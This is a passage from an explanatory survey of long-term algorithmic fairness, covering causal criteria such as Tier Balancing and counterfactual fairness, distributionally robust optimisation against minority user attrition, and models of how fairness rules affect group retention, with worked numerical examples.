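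The set-up favours the new policy in two ways. Hu and Zhang gave it the true rule for how features change, which a lender would have to estimate. The simulation also adds 1.0 to one group's features in every round and only 0.2 to the other's, whatever the lender decides, so gaps tend to grow under any policy that doesn't counteract them, and the conventional rules didn't cause all of the growth shown in the table.

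*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* cites a 2024 result in which forbidding a policy to use group membership directly got in the way of long-term fairness, presumably because correcting an inherited gap can require treating the groups differently for a while. *A Causal Lens* also splits the gap in how much two groups' qualifications improve into three parts: the gap that would remain if the lender rejected everyone, which comes from the environment; the immediate effect of decisions; and their delayed effect through people's later circumstances. In its lending simulations, training changed the immediate part much more than the delayed part.

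### Balancing a hidden cause

Equal acceptance rates, or even equal credit scores, may hide differences in people's underlying circumstances. *Tier Balancing* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines long-term fairness by an unobserved variable, a person's tier (H), which in lending stands for socio-economic status. H lies between 0 and 1 and equals the chance that the person would repay. A series of decisions achieves Tier Balancing if, at the end, tier is statistically independent of group.

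Each round changes the tier by the rule

H′ = min{1, H × [1 + α_D (2D − 1) + α_Y (2Y − 1)]},

where D is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, and Y is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if not. If α_D = 0.1 and α_Y = 0.2, the tier of someone who gets a loan and repays grows by 30%, and that of a person who would have repaid but gets no loan grows by 10%. A borrower who defaults loses 10%, and a rejected applicant who would have defaulted loses 30%. Under this rule, a loan is always better for the applicant than a refusal, unlike in the one-step model.

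Tang and colleagues proved that one round of decisions generally can't achieve Tier Balancing. Suppose a person would have a tier of 0.5 as a member of A and 0.6 as a member of B. To make these equal, the multiplier applied in A would have to be exactly 1.2 times the one applied in B. The four possible multipliers (1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7) give ratios such as 1.18 and 1.22, but never 1.2. Apart from an exact match, the exceptions are extreme, such as a population in which everyone would repay but only one group gets loans. The proof requires each person to have the same tier in either group, which is stricter than the definition might suggest, because independence needs only the same distribution of tiers in both groups.

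Lending to exactly the people who would repay always widens the gap under the paper's assumptions, even though this policy satisfies equalized odds and makes no errors. With the numbers above, someone with a tier of 0.7 moves to 0.784 on average, while someone at 0.5 stays at 0.5. The gap kept growing over 20 simulated rounds.

A counterfactually fair policy, which gives each person the decision they would have received as a member of another group, can do better. Tang and colleagues proved that such a policy can narrow the gap in a round if repayment itself doesn't affect the tier, decisions affect the tier strongly enough, and the lender doesn't accept too many people for each one it rejects. When they started from the 2003 credit scores and retrained the policy every round, the gap shrank until about round 12 and then grew.

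The possibility result is less encouraging than it looks, because a lender could reduce the measured gap by refusing loans. If a person's tier would be 0.4 in one group and 0.6 in the other, with α_D = 0.2 and α_Y = 0, accepting them widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.24. Rejecting them lowers both tiers and narrows the gap to 0.16. Acceptance narrows the gap only when the higher tier is capped at 1.

### Causes that nobody recorded

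Everything a lender calculates from a diagram depends on the diagram being right. Zemel warns that there are no guarantees otherwise, and is especially concerned about unobserved common causes.

Suppose half the applicants with a score of 600 have secure jobs and an 80% chance of repaying, and the other half have a 40% chance. A loan officer asks about their jobs, lends only to those with secure jobs and doesn't record their answers. In the bank's records, 80% of borrowers with this score repaid. A bank that breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay might then accept everyone with this score, but only 60% of them would repay. Weighting the records by score and group can't correct this, because the accepted and rejected applicants differ in job security, which the records omit.

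The sensitivity tests by Creager and colleagues don't cover this problem, because they varied the form of the equations but kept the arrows in the causal graph fixed. Hu and Zhang acknowledge that even without hidden common causes, some arrangements of paths make a path-specific effect impossible to calculate from observational data. They leave a method for bounding such effects to later work.

The way people enter the data can also link group membership to a hidden trait. If people from group A apply only when they are unusually determined, group and determination will be linked among applicants, even if they aren't in the population. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) argues that models that make the usual assumption of independent hidden causes often can't represent the correct counterfactuals.

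### Counterfactuals that no experiment can check

More data would help with unrecorded causes, but some assumptions can't be tested with any data. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, shows that two causal models can predict the same results for every possible observation and experiment, even though one implies that a policy is counterfactually fair and the other implies that it isn't.

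In a simplified version of the argument, there are two groups, and in each, half the people score 600 and half score 700. In one model, everyone would have had the same score in the other group. In another, each person would have had an equal chance of either score in the other group, whatever their actual score. Both models fit the data perfectly, and would still fit them if someone could assign people to groups at random. A lender that accepts everyone with a score of 700 is counterfactually fair in the first model but not in the second, where half the applicants would have received a different decision in the other group.

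Silva concludes that such models are conjectures to revise as evidence comes in, and favours reporting the range of answers that the evidence allows. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) shows how to separate the untestable choice in a model from the testable part, so that an analyst can change one without changing the other. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that in some settings an ordinary statistical test is enough to check counterfactual fairness. For example, if race affects which crimes the police record but not who commits them, a prediction of reoffending is counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies demographic parity. To rely on that test, someone must still establish that race has no effect on who commits crimes.

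This weakness affects some uses of causal models much more than others. Off-policy evaluation needs only the average effect of a policy, which an experiment could check. Tang and colleagues track the gap between each person's tier and the tier the same person would have had in another group, so whether the gap shrinks can depend on an assumption nobody can test.

### Can race be a cause?

Some critics object to the causal arrows from race on conceptual grounds, whatever the data. Anthis and Veitch give the example of Bob, a Black defendant. Supposing that Bob is white might mean supposing that his parents were white, or that his grandparents were. It also leaves open whether he grew up in the same mostly Black neighbourhood. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that an analyst must first specify what the racial categories are and what it means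 to suppose a different version of the person.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) sets out a stronger form of the objection, which it attributes to Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu. A causal model must allow someone to change one variable while leaving the equations for the others unchanged. But if race is socially constructed, then names, schools and neighbourhoods are part of what race is, and nobody can change race while holding them fixed. For example, a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, means something different on a white applicant's CV than on a Black applicant's.

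One reply is to study what a decision-maker perceives. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned names to CVs, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) notes the criticism that perception doesn't capture everything race involves, and describes two alternatives. Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson would ask about factors that someone could change, such as education or socio-economic status. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow treat race as a "bundle of sticks" and examine the separate parts.

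Mossé and colleagues keep race as a cause but place it at a higher level of description than the features that make it up. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one because it is crimson, and also because it is red. The object can't change from red to blue without changing its shade. Similarly, race causes worse treatment if a change in the features that make it up causes worse treatment. The analyst still has to decide which features those are. Mossé and colleagues regard this as partly a moral judgement, which their method makes explicit but doesn't settle.

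Creager and colleagues acknowledge the dispute when discussing the arrow from race to credit score in their causal graph. The dispute matters little for policy interventions, which change the decision and use race only to sort people into groups. But it is a serious problem for the definitions by Hu and Zhang and by Tang and colleagues, because both depend on what would have happened if a person had belonged to another group.

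### Criteria that leave everyone worse off

Even if the model is right and the counterfactuals are clear, a causal criterion can produce bad policies. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) considers a college that wants more graduates and a more diverse student body. People may disagree about how much diversity matters, but the paper assumes that nobody counts it as a disadvantage. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if all these people would prefer another policy with the same number of places.

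Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and two criteria based on what would happen to applicants if admitted almost always lead to such policies. Here "almost always" means that a population drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. A fifth criterion, which compares how rejected applicants would have done, can avoid such policies in general, but not in common cases where the disadvantaged group has a lower average graduation rate. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, all five criteria led to fewer graduates and less diversity than the college could have had.

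If a college sees only race and test scores and must remove the influence of race on scores, it may have to admit everyone with the same probability. Some type of applicant has the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires that chance to equal the average chance of all the people this applicant might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group must have the highest chance too. The same argument in reverse shows that everyone in the first group must also have it. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age had no connection with race, it could admit people by age but still not by score.

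Admitting students by lottery can greatly reduce the number who graduate. In a hypothetical example, a college has 50 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Strong applicants graduate 90% of the time and weak ones 30%. Group A has 20 strong applicants and B has 50. A lottery admits 25 people from A and produces 25.5 graduates on average. If the college instead admits 26 people from A (20 strong and six weak) and 24 strong applicants from B, it produces 41.4 graduates on average.

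The lottery result depends on the counterfactuals being random. If belonging to the other group would change every applicant's score by the same amount, the college could use two cut-offs that differ by that amount and still satisfy the criterion. Nilforoshan and colleagues reasonably consider this unlikely, but Silva showed that nobody can test this kind of assumption. So we can't tell from the data whether the criterion permits a sensible policy or requires a lottery.

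Anthis and Veitch partly defend causal fairness. If race and success are linked in the records only because of how people were selected into them, a counterfactually fair prediction can be the most accurate one in a population without that selection bias. This answers the objection that fairness reduces accuracy, but not the theorem, in which a policy's value already depends on applicants' true prospects.

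Another response is to choose a different criterion. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) proposes one based on how decisions affect people's lives, and finds that many undominated policies satisfy it. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) agrees that causal criteria can favour intuitively unfair policies, and suggests improving the goal the decision-maker maximises instead of adding a constraint.

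The theorem also doesn't cover people who care about how a college reaches its decisions as well as who graduates. Someone who thinks it wrong for race to affect admission through unequal schooling might accept fewer graduates to prevent it, but might not accept a lottery that also admits fewer people from the disadvantaged group. The theorem counts against causal criteria but not against causal models, because the college must still estimate how the applicants it used to reject would have done if admitted in order to find the policy that everyone prefers.

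## Why can training for average accuracy drive a minority away?

Most of the models so far keep the same people in the population and let decisions change their scores or skills. But people can also leave, as in the first example, where demographic parity returned only because sixteen people from group A stopped applying. Departures matter even more when a service trains its model on its own users, as a voice assistant might, because people who leave stop supplying data. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models what happens when such a service keeps retraining.

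### What the average hides

Developers usually train a model to minimise its average loss, where the loss measures how badly the model serves a user. A group that makes up a tenth of the users has only a tenth of the weight in the average, so the model can serve that group badly and still have a low average loss.

Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for 900 users and 30% wrong for 100 users with a different accent. Its overall error is (45 + 30) / 1,000 = 7.5%. If half of the smaller group stops using it, the overall error falls to (45 + 15) / 950 = 6.3%, even though the recogniser hasn't become more accurate for anyone.

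Retraining can then make things worse for the smaller group. Suppose another model has error rates of 4.5% for the larger group and 35% for the smaller one. With all 1,000 users, its overall error would have been 7.55%, so the service had no reason to prefer it. With the 950 who remain, its overall error is 6.1%, so the service switches to it, and the 50 people left in the smaller group get a worse product.

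An average can also hide harm when nobody leaves. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed two of the 32 layers in a speech model's audio encoder to make the model more efficient. The overall word error rate fell from 21.6% to 21.1%, but the rate for Black speakers, already the highest of any ethnic group, rose from 27.2% to 28.1%.

### How a fair start becomes unfair

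In the model of Hashimoto and colleagues, the number of users in group k changes each round according to

Nₖ(t + 1) = Nₖ(t) ν(Rₖ(t)) + bₖ,

where Rₖ is the group's average loss, ν is the retention rate, which falls as the loss rises, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. The service then retrains on whoever is present. The sizes of the groups therefore determine the model, and the model determines the next sizes.

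A state in which two groups have equal sizes and equal losses can be steady, but it may be unstable. Suppose a service must choose one setting, θ, for everyone. One group wants −1 and the other wants +1, and each person's loss is the squared distance from θ to what they want. The average loss is lowest when θ is the average of what users want. If the groups are the same size, that average is 0, and everyone has a loss of 1. Let the fraction of a group that stays each round be e^(−R), where R is the group's average loss. Then 37% of users stay, and if 1,000 newcomers join each group every round, both groups hold steady at about 1,582 people.

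Suppose that, by chance, one group is 1% above this size and the other 1% below it. The setting moves by 0.01 towards the larger group, whose loss falls to 0.98 while the smaller group's rises to 1.02. More of the larger group stays, so the imbalance grows to 1.1% in the next round. At first, the imbalance doubles about every seven rounds. Eventually the setting is almost exactly what the larger group wants, and new users in the smaller group have a loss of nearly 4, so 98% of them leave after one round. Meanwhile, the average loss across all users falls from 1 towards zero.

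Hashimoto and colleagues derived a general condition for this. With K groups of equal size and equal loss, the steady state is unstable if

ρ > K (1 − ν) / |ν′|,

where |ν′| is how quickly retention falls as the loss rises, and ρ measures how strongly a small shift in the groups' shares helps one group at another's expense. Formally, ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix ∇L H⁻¹ ∇Lᵀ. Here ∇L contains the rate at which each group's loss changes with the model's parameters, and H is the curvature of the average loss. In the example, the two rates are 2 and −2 and the curvature is 2, so ρ = 4. The right-hand side is 2 × 0.632 / 0.368 = 3.4, so the fair state is unstable.

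More impatient users can make the fair state stable. If retention were e^(−2R), only 14% would stay each round and the right-hand side would be 6.4. Newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers, would then outweigh the users who stayed. But if the loss is the plain distance instead of its square, no retention rate can stabilise the fair state, because even the slightest majority gets exactly the setting it wants.

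Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that starts with similar accuracy for two groups of equal size. Each group gains 1,000 newcomers per round, and people leave in proportion to the errors they experience. In most runs, one group's accuracy dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds. The best straight-line rule for one group is right only half the time for the other. A group with that error rate levels off at 2,000 users, while a group with no errors grows by 1,000 every round.

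A gap in representation can keep growing even under some common fairness rules, as Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) proved in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*. All these results assume that people leave when a service works badly for them, and only field evidence can show whether they do.

### Protecting a group nobody has identified

A service that knew everyone's group could simply give the smaller group more weight in training. Online services often don't know, and may not know which groups to look for. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore proposed distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the worst average loss that any moderate reweighting of the data could produce:

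R_DRO(θ; r) = max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)], subject to D(Q, P) ≤ r.

P is the actual data, Q is a reweighted version of it, and ℓ is the loss on one record Z. If w is a record's weight in Q relative to P, the distance D is the average of (w − 1)².

Suppose a group makes up a tenth of the users. A Q that counts only that group gives each member a weight of 10 and everyone else a weight of zero, so its distance from P is 0.1 × 9² + 0.9 × 1² = 9. If r is at least 9, the maximum is taken over a set that includes this Q, so R_DRO is at least as high as the group's loss. The same is true of any other group that makes up at least a tenth of the users, including groups nobody has thought of. Minimising R_DRO therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of every such group.

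For a minimum group share α, Hashimoto and colleagues set the radius r = (1/α − 1)², which is 81 when α is a tenth. A radius of 1/α − 1, or 9, is enough for the argument. The larger radius also covers any set of records that makes up at least 1.2% of the data, so it protects much smaller groups than intended.

The maximum over reweightings looks hard to calculate, but it has an equivalent dual form:

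R_DRO(θ; r) = min over η of { √(1 + r) × √E_P[max(ℓ(θ; Z) − η, 0)²] + η }.

(Hashimoto and colleagues print a slightly larger constant than √(1 + r). The one here matches Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), *DORO*.) The number η is a cut-off: records with a loss below it don't count, and those above it count by the square of the excess, so the largest losses dominate. For a given η, the service can train its model in the usual way on the squared excess, and then search for the best η.

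Suppose that 90% of users want a setting of −1 and 10% want +1. Training for average loss sets it to −0.8, which gives the large group a loss of 0.04 and the small group a loss of 3.24. DRO with r = 9 sets it to 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. The setting stays at 0 as the groups' sizes change, provided neither falls below 10% of users, so the feedback stops. But the average loss nearly triples, from 0.36 to 1, and 90% of users are worse off.

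*Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe, 2022) found a similar trade-off in simulated data with a 20% minority, where people changed their features in response to the model. After 30 rounds of retraining, the model trained on average loss was 89% accurate for the majority and 54% for the minority. The model trained with DRO was 69% accurate for the majority and 67% for the minority, but its overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 83% for the average-loss model.

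Hashimoto and colleagues defend this priority for the worst-off with John Rawls's theory of justice. They acknowledge that the standard criticisms of Rawls, such as that his theory is extremely risk-averse, apply here too, and they don't try to settle that debate.

They also proved that keeping the worst loss low enough protects a group's size over time. For example, suppose no group retains more than 90% of its members each round, and one group starts with more than a tenth of the users and supplies a fifth of the newcomers. Its share stays above a tenth as long as it retains at least 80% of its members each round. A service would struggle to check this in advance, because it would need to know how retention depends on loss. In the classifier simulation, DRO kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%, and at 75% even when its share was as low as 1%.

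### The autocomplete test

Hashimoto and colleagues then tried DRO on software that suggests the next word as someone types. They used 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had classified, by estimated demographics, as African-American English or Standard American English. They trained systems that predict each word from the one before it, using training sets in which African-American English made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the tweets. For each percentage, they trained one system on average loss and one with DRO.

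The participants were 1,000 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 for each combination of system and language variety. Each retyped ten tweets in one variety with the help of the suggestions, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use such a system for their own writing. The researchers used the share who said yes as the retention rate. They interpolated between the five mixtures and simulated how the user population would change.

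For African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for Standard American English. Under DRO, the minority variety scored higher than the majority one. Participants' comments suggest they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the training loss didn't quite measure what they cared about.

This is useful evidence that a different training objective can noticeably change how people experience a product, but weaker evidence about whether they leave. The researchers assigned participants a variety of English to retype without recruiting speakers of it, so someone retyping African-American English might never use it. The test also measured a stated intention after a single session, and the later rounds were simulated, so nobody left.

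### Bad data can look like a badly served minority

DRO gives the most weight to the records with the highest losses. Some of these records come from people the model serves badly, but others contain errors. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to bad data.

Zhai and colleagues showed that the problem is serious, using 5,049 court records to predict reoffending. DRO was less accurate than average-loss training, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. It became accurate and stable after they removed the 1,000 records that an ordinary model fitted worst. When they then flipped a fifth of the remaining labels, average-loss training lost little accuracy, but DRO became much worse again.

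The remedy, DORO, discards a small fraction of the highest-loss records at each training step and applies DRO to the rest. The table shows accuracy for the worst-served group in each dataset.

| Task | Average-loss training | DRO | DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending | 68.8% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| Recognising blond hair in photos | 53.9% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Detecting toxic comments | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

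DORO's advantage over DRO is clear only on the reoffending task; on the other two, the margins of error overlap. A variant of DRO that averages the loss over a fixed share of records, those with the highest losses, gained more from the filter, and its score on the photos rose from 66% to 72%. Both forms of DRO also cut overall accuracy on the photos from 95% to below 85%.

A high loss can come from a wrong label or from a person the model serves badly, and the filter doesn't distinguish between the two. In the photo data, the smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the records, and the filter worked best when it discarded 0.5% of all records. In the worst case, those would all come from the smallest group, which would lose more than half of its records.

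The minimum group size was also hard to choose. DORO did best on the photos with an assumed minimum of 25%, about thirty times the true figure. Zhai and colleagues chose such settings, and the final models, by checking accuracy on data with group labels. They found no satisfactory way to choose them without labels, which weakens the method's main attraction, that it can train without group labels.

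In later theoretical work, Cao and Li (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, guarantee good worst-group performance even with arbitrarily corrupted labels, but only for a single-neuron model with groups known in advance. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) still describes the kind of DRO that Hashimoto and colleagues used as inherently vulnerable to outliers.

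### When the bound gives little protection

The ceiling that DRO lowers can be far above any group's actual loss. It is tight if everyone in a group has the same loss. But suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a share p of all answers is wrong, the worst reweighting raises it to

p + √(r p (1 − p)),

or to 1 if that is smaller. With r = 9, the speech recogniser's overall error of 7.5% becomes 87%, although the worse-served group's error is only 30%.

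This formula depends only on the overall error, not on who suffers the errors. A model with 8% errors in both groups would score 89%, and DRO would choose the unequal one instead. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that with this loss, DRO and average-loss training rank models in the same order, unless the worst case has already reached 100%. Developers normally train with smoother losses, which also depend on the model's confidence in a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues showed that even with these losses, DRO amounts to average-loss training with a steeper loss, which makes it more sensitive to outliers.

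Reweighting may also make little difference in large models. If a model has enough parameters to fit every training record perfectly, all the losses can reach zero, whatever their weights. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that in linear models and very wide neural networks, methods that reweight records, including most forms of DRO, then end up close to the model that average-loss training would find. Regularisation, a penalty that discourages a close fit, doesn't change this unless it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. The successful simulations avoid this problem because a single straight line or setting can't suit both groups perfectly.

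Hashimoto and colleagues themselves consider DRO unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions. The high-loss records it protects may not match the groups that have historically faced discrimination.

### Recent tests on larger models

In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) tested a related method, group DRO, on two large pretrained speech models. The developer using this method knows the groups, which here are languages, and increases the weight of whichever has the highest loss. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO raised the error for the worst-served language in seven of 14 settings and the average error in all 14.

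The trouble was that losses weren't comparable across languages. Longer recordings produce higher losses even when the transcript is good, so Spanish got a large weight although the models transcribed it well. For long stretches of training, one language got nearly all the weight. Bartelds and colleagues fixed this by comparing batches of equal duration and slowing the growth of weights that were already large. Their version reduced the worst language's error in every setting, and in the best case the share of characters wrong in that language fell from 97% to 51%.

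Group DRO has also helped with language models. In a small test on mathematics problems, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used it to raise the success rate on the worst-performing group from 33.9% to 39.6%, although these were groups of problems, not people. Both studies used fixed data, so neither tested whether the method keeps users from leaving.

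Speech recognisers still make more errors on some accents than on others. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 English recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets in *Connecting the Dots*. The average gap in word error between a standard accent and the worst-served one ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank reliably over time in only two datasets. Metzger and colleagues attribute this mainly to developers' choice of benchmarks, which consistently test mainstream American English but only sometimes test other accents. A developer can therefore release a model that is much worse for a minority accent without noticing, even if no user has left.

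## Which fairness rule keeps every group taking part?

Worst-case training suits services that don't know who belongs to which group. Services with that information could instead enforce a fairness criterion in every round. In their 2019 paper on group retention, Zhang and colleagues showed that this keeps the groups in balance only if the criterion equalises whatever makes people leave. Several common criteria often don't equalise it, so a small gap in representation can keep growing.

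### The retention model

Zhang and colleagues use the same retention equation as Hashimoto and colleagues, in which the number of users next round is this round's number times the retention rate ν, plus b new arrivals. But their decision-maker can set a different cut-off for each group instead of training one model for everyone. Each round, it picks the pair of cut-offs with the fewest errors overall among those that satisfy its fairness criterion.

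If the retention rate stays constant, a group settles at the size where departures equal arrivals:

N = b / (1 − ν).

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups join every month. If 95% of group B and 90% of group A stay each month, B settles at 100/0.05 = 2,000 users and A at 100/0.10 = 1,000. If a new policy then raises B's rate to 96% and lowers A's to 85%, the groups settle at 2,500 and 667, and A's share of users drops from 33% to 21%. The drop is gradual, and A still has 950 users one month after the change.

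### Why a gap keeps growing

Zhang and colleagues proved that once a gap opens, it keeps growing if the decision-maker's best policy retains more of one group and less of the other whenever the first group makes up a larger share of users. They call this the monotonicity condition. The group with the lower retention rate then loses share in every round, and its retention rate keeps falling while the other group's keeps rising. They assume that the groups start in proportion to their arrivals and are still growing, as they would be in a new service.

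The condition is easy to meet. Suppose a service must satisfy demographic parity and can choose between two pairs of cut-offs. The first pair gives wrong decisions to 10% of A and 6% of B, and retains 90% of A and 95% of B. The second gives wrong decisions to 15% of A and 3% of B, and retains 85% of A and 96% of B. When the groups are equal in size, the first pair has the lower average error (8% against 9%), so the service uses it. B gradually becomes the larger group because more of its members stay. In month 32, B's share passes 62.5%, which gives the second pair the lower average error. The service switches, and A shrinks from 966 users towards 667.

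In general, the condition holds if the decision-maker minimises average error, people leave because of errors in their own group, and a change in the groups' shares always changes both groups' error rates. Zhang and colleagues proved this for a common cut-off, demographic parity and equal opportunity. They define equal opportunity as equal false positive rates, meaning that unqualified people have the same chance of acceptance in both groups, but they say the analysis is essentially the same for qualified people. The proof assumes that policies use a single score, and that the score distributions are fixed and separate qualified from unqualified people fairly well. If decisions also slowly change people's scores, or the mix of qualified and unqualified people, the gap can grow even faster.

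In this model, the fairness criteria create the feedback loop. All three tie the two cut-offs together, so raising one means raising the other. The chosen pair is a compromise between the best cut-off for A and the best for B, weighted towards the larger group. Without a criterion, a decision-maker who could set separate cut-offs would minimise each group's errors, whatever its size. One group might still be smaller because it is harder to judge, but being smaller wouldn't increase its errors and shrink it further.

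### Equal loss and its price

Another criterion, equal loss, requires the same error rate in both groups. If that rate is L and A makes up a share s of users, the average error is

sL + (1 − s)L = L.

The shares cancel, so the best policy no longer depends on them. When people leave because of errors, both groups also have the same retention rate, and their sizes stay in proportion to their arrivals.

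However, equal loss can make decisions worse for the better-served group. Suppose the lowest possible error rates in the example are 9% for A and 3% for B, and that a group with a 9% error rate keeps 91% of its members.

| Policy | Errors in A | Errors in B | Users from A | Users from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, before the switch | 10% | 6% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Demographic parity, after the switch | 15% | 3% | 667 | 2,500 |
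| Equal loss | 9% | 9% | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| Separate cut-offs, no criterion | 9% | 3% | 1,111 | 2,500 |

The user numbers are the sizes each group would eventually reach if the policy stayed the same. Equal loss eventually keeps 444 more people from A than demographic parity does, but separate cut-offs would keep just as many from A without driving anyone from B away. Zhang and colleagues judge a criterion by whether it keeps the groups' sizes in proportion to their arrivals. Someone who cares more about how many people the service treats well should probably prefer separate cut-offs. These may not be possible for a speech recogniser that uses one model for everybody.

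### Other reasons to leave

People may also leave because the decision-maker treats qualified and unqualified members of their own group too much alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of financial assistance, where people expect more awards to go to those who qualify. They measure the difference in treatment as

D = (share of the group that is qualified and accepted) − (share that is unqualified and accepted),

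which equals the group's qualified share minus its error rate. Within a group, fewer errors therefore mean a larger difference, and the result about growing gaps applies to this cause as well.

But equal loss no longer keeps the groups in proportion. If 40% of A and 60% of B are qualified and both groups have a 10% error rate, D is 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, so more people from A leave. To equalise D, the decision-maker would have to make B's error rate 20 points higher than A's, which would be hard to defend as fair.

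Each cause of departure needs its own rule:

| Why people leave | What the groups must have in common |
|---|---|
| Wrong decisions of either kind | Error rate (equal loss) |
| Rejection | Acceptance rate (demographic parity) |
| False positives | False positive rate (equal opportunity, as defined here) |
| Too little difference in treatment within the group | Qualified share minus error rate |

None of the four criteria that Zhang and colleagues tested kept the groups in proportion in a simulation where qualified people left because of errors about qualified people, and unqualified people left because of errors about unqualified people. An example shows how equal loss can fail. Suppose 100 people join each group every month, half of them qualified, and everyone who gets a wrong decision leaves. The policy is wrong about 10% of qualified and 10% of unqualified people in group A, and about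 2% and 18% in group B, so the error rate among newcomers is 10% in both groups. Group A settles at 50/0.1 + 50/0.1 = 1,000 people and group B at 50/0.02 + 50/0.18 = 2,778, of whom 90% are qualified.

### Shrinking and vanishing

When the cut-offs stop changing, the ratio of the two groups approaches

N_A / N_B = (b_A / b_B) × (1 − ν_B) / (1 − ν_A).

With equal arrivals and retention rates of 85% for A and 96% for B, the ratio of A's size to B's is 0.04/0.15 = 0.27, so A shrinks but does not disappear. Even if nobody from A stayed more than a month, its latest 100 newcomers would make up 4% of users. A's share gets close to zero only if hardly anyone leaves B. If B retained 99.9% of its members and A still retained 85%, B would grow to 100,000, and A's 667 people would be 0.7% of the total.

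The steady supply of newcomers is what protects A, and a service with a bad reputation might not have one. In a variant of the model, errors put off newcomers as well as current users, so that

N(t + 1) = (N(t) + b) ν.

A group with a 10% retention rate would then settle at 11 people. Zhang and colleagues also used this variant to compare a decision-maker that knows the true score distributions with one that learns them from its remaining users. The gap grew more when the decision-maker had to learn, because the shrinking group supplied too few records.

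A group can disappear completely if newcomers resemble the people already there. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe a platform with 1,000 users, of whom 495 belong to one group and 505 to the other. In each round, a user from the first group has a 40% chance of getting a recommendation, and one from the second group has a 50% chance. Anyone who gets none leaves, and the replacement comes from each group with a probability equal to its current share. If p is the first group's share, its expected share in the next round is

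p′ = 0.9p + 0.1p².

Under this formula, the share falls from 49.5% to 26% after ten rounds and 11% after twenty, and it continues towards zero. If half of all newcomers always came from each group, the share would settle at 45%. A modest difference in retention therefore shrinks a group's share more on a platform that recruits through its users' friends than on one that recruits from the general public.

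### Deriving a rule from the way people respond

Zhang and colleagues give a method for finding the right criterion when the decision-maker knows why people come and go. For every pair of cut-offs, the method calculates the sizes at which the groups would settle, and it discards pairs that lead to no stable sizes. The criterion consists of the remaining pairs for which N_A/N_B comes closest to b_A/b_B, and the decision-maker can choose any of them.

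For example, suppose a lender's error rate affects how many potential newcomers apply, and its acceptance rate affects how many applicants return. If a group has b potential newcomers, a fraction c of them apply, and a fraction ν of applicants return, the group settles at bc/(1 − ν) people, so the criterion requires c/(1 − ν) to be the same for both groups. With 100 potential newcomers each, A might have 60% applying and 80% returning, while B has 90% applying and 70% returning. Both groups settle at 300 people, although the lender satisfies neither equal loss nor demographic parity.

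This method accounts only for the groups' eventual representation. In simulations, representation was uneven in the early rounds even when the decision-maker used pairs very close to the ideal. The more serious difficulty is knowing how people respond, which Zhang and colleagues leave for future work to measure.

Their own tests assume how people will respond. In one set of simulations, the retention rate was 1 minus the error rate, and 20,000 people arrived per round, split equally or three to one in either direction. Equal loss kept the groups in proportion throughout. Under the other three criteria, the group with the lower error rate came to make up most of the population, even in some cases where more people from the other group arrived. Small changes in arrivals could also greatly change the final population.

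Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers on the Adult dataset, a set of census records showing whether each person earned at least $50,000 a year. They compared groups defined by sex, race and nationality. The dataset doesn't track people arriving or leaving, so they simulated both with the same retention formula. The groups' shares again moved steadily towards a limit. The records make the error rates more realistic but provide no evidence that anyone would leave.

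### Limiting the gap in participation directly

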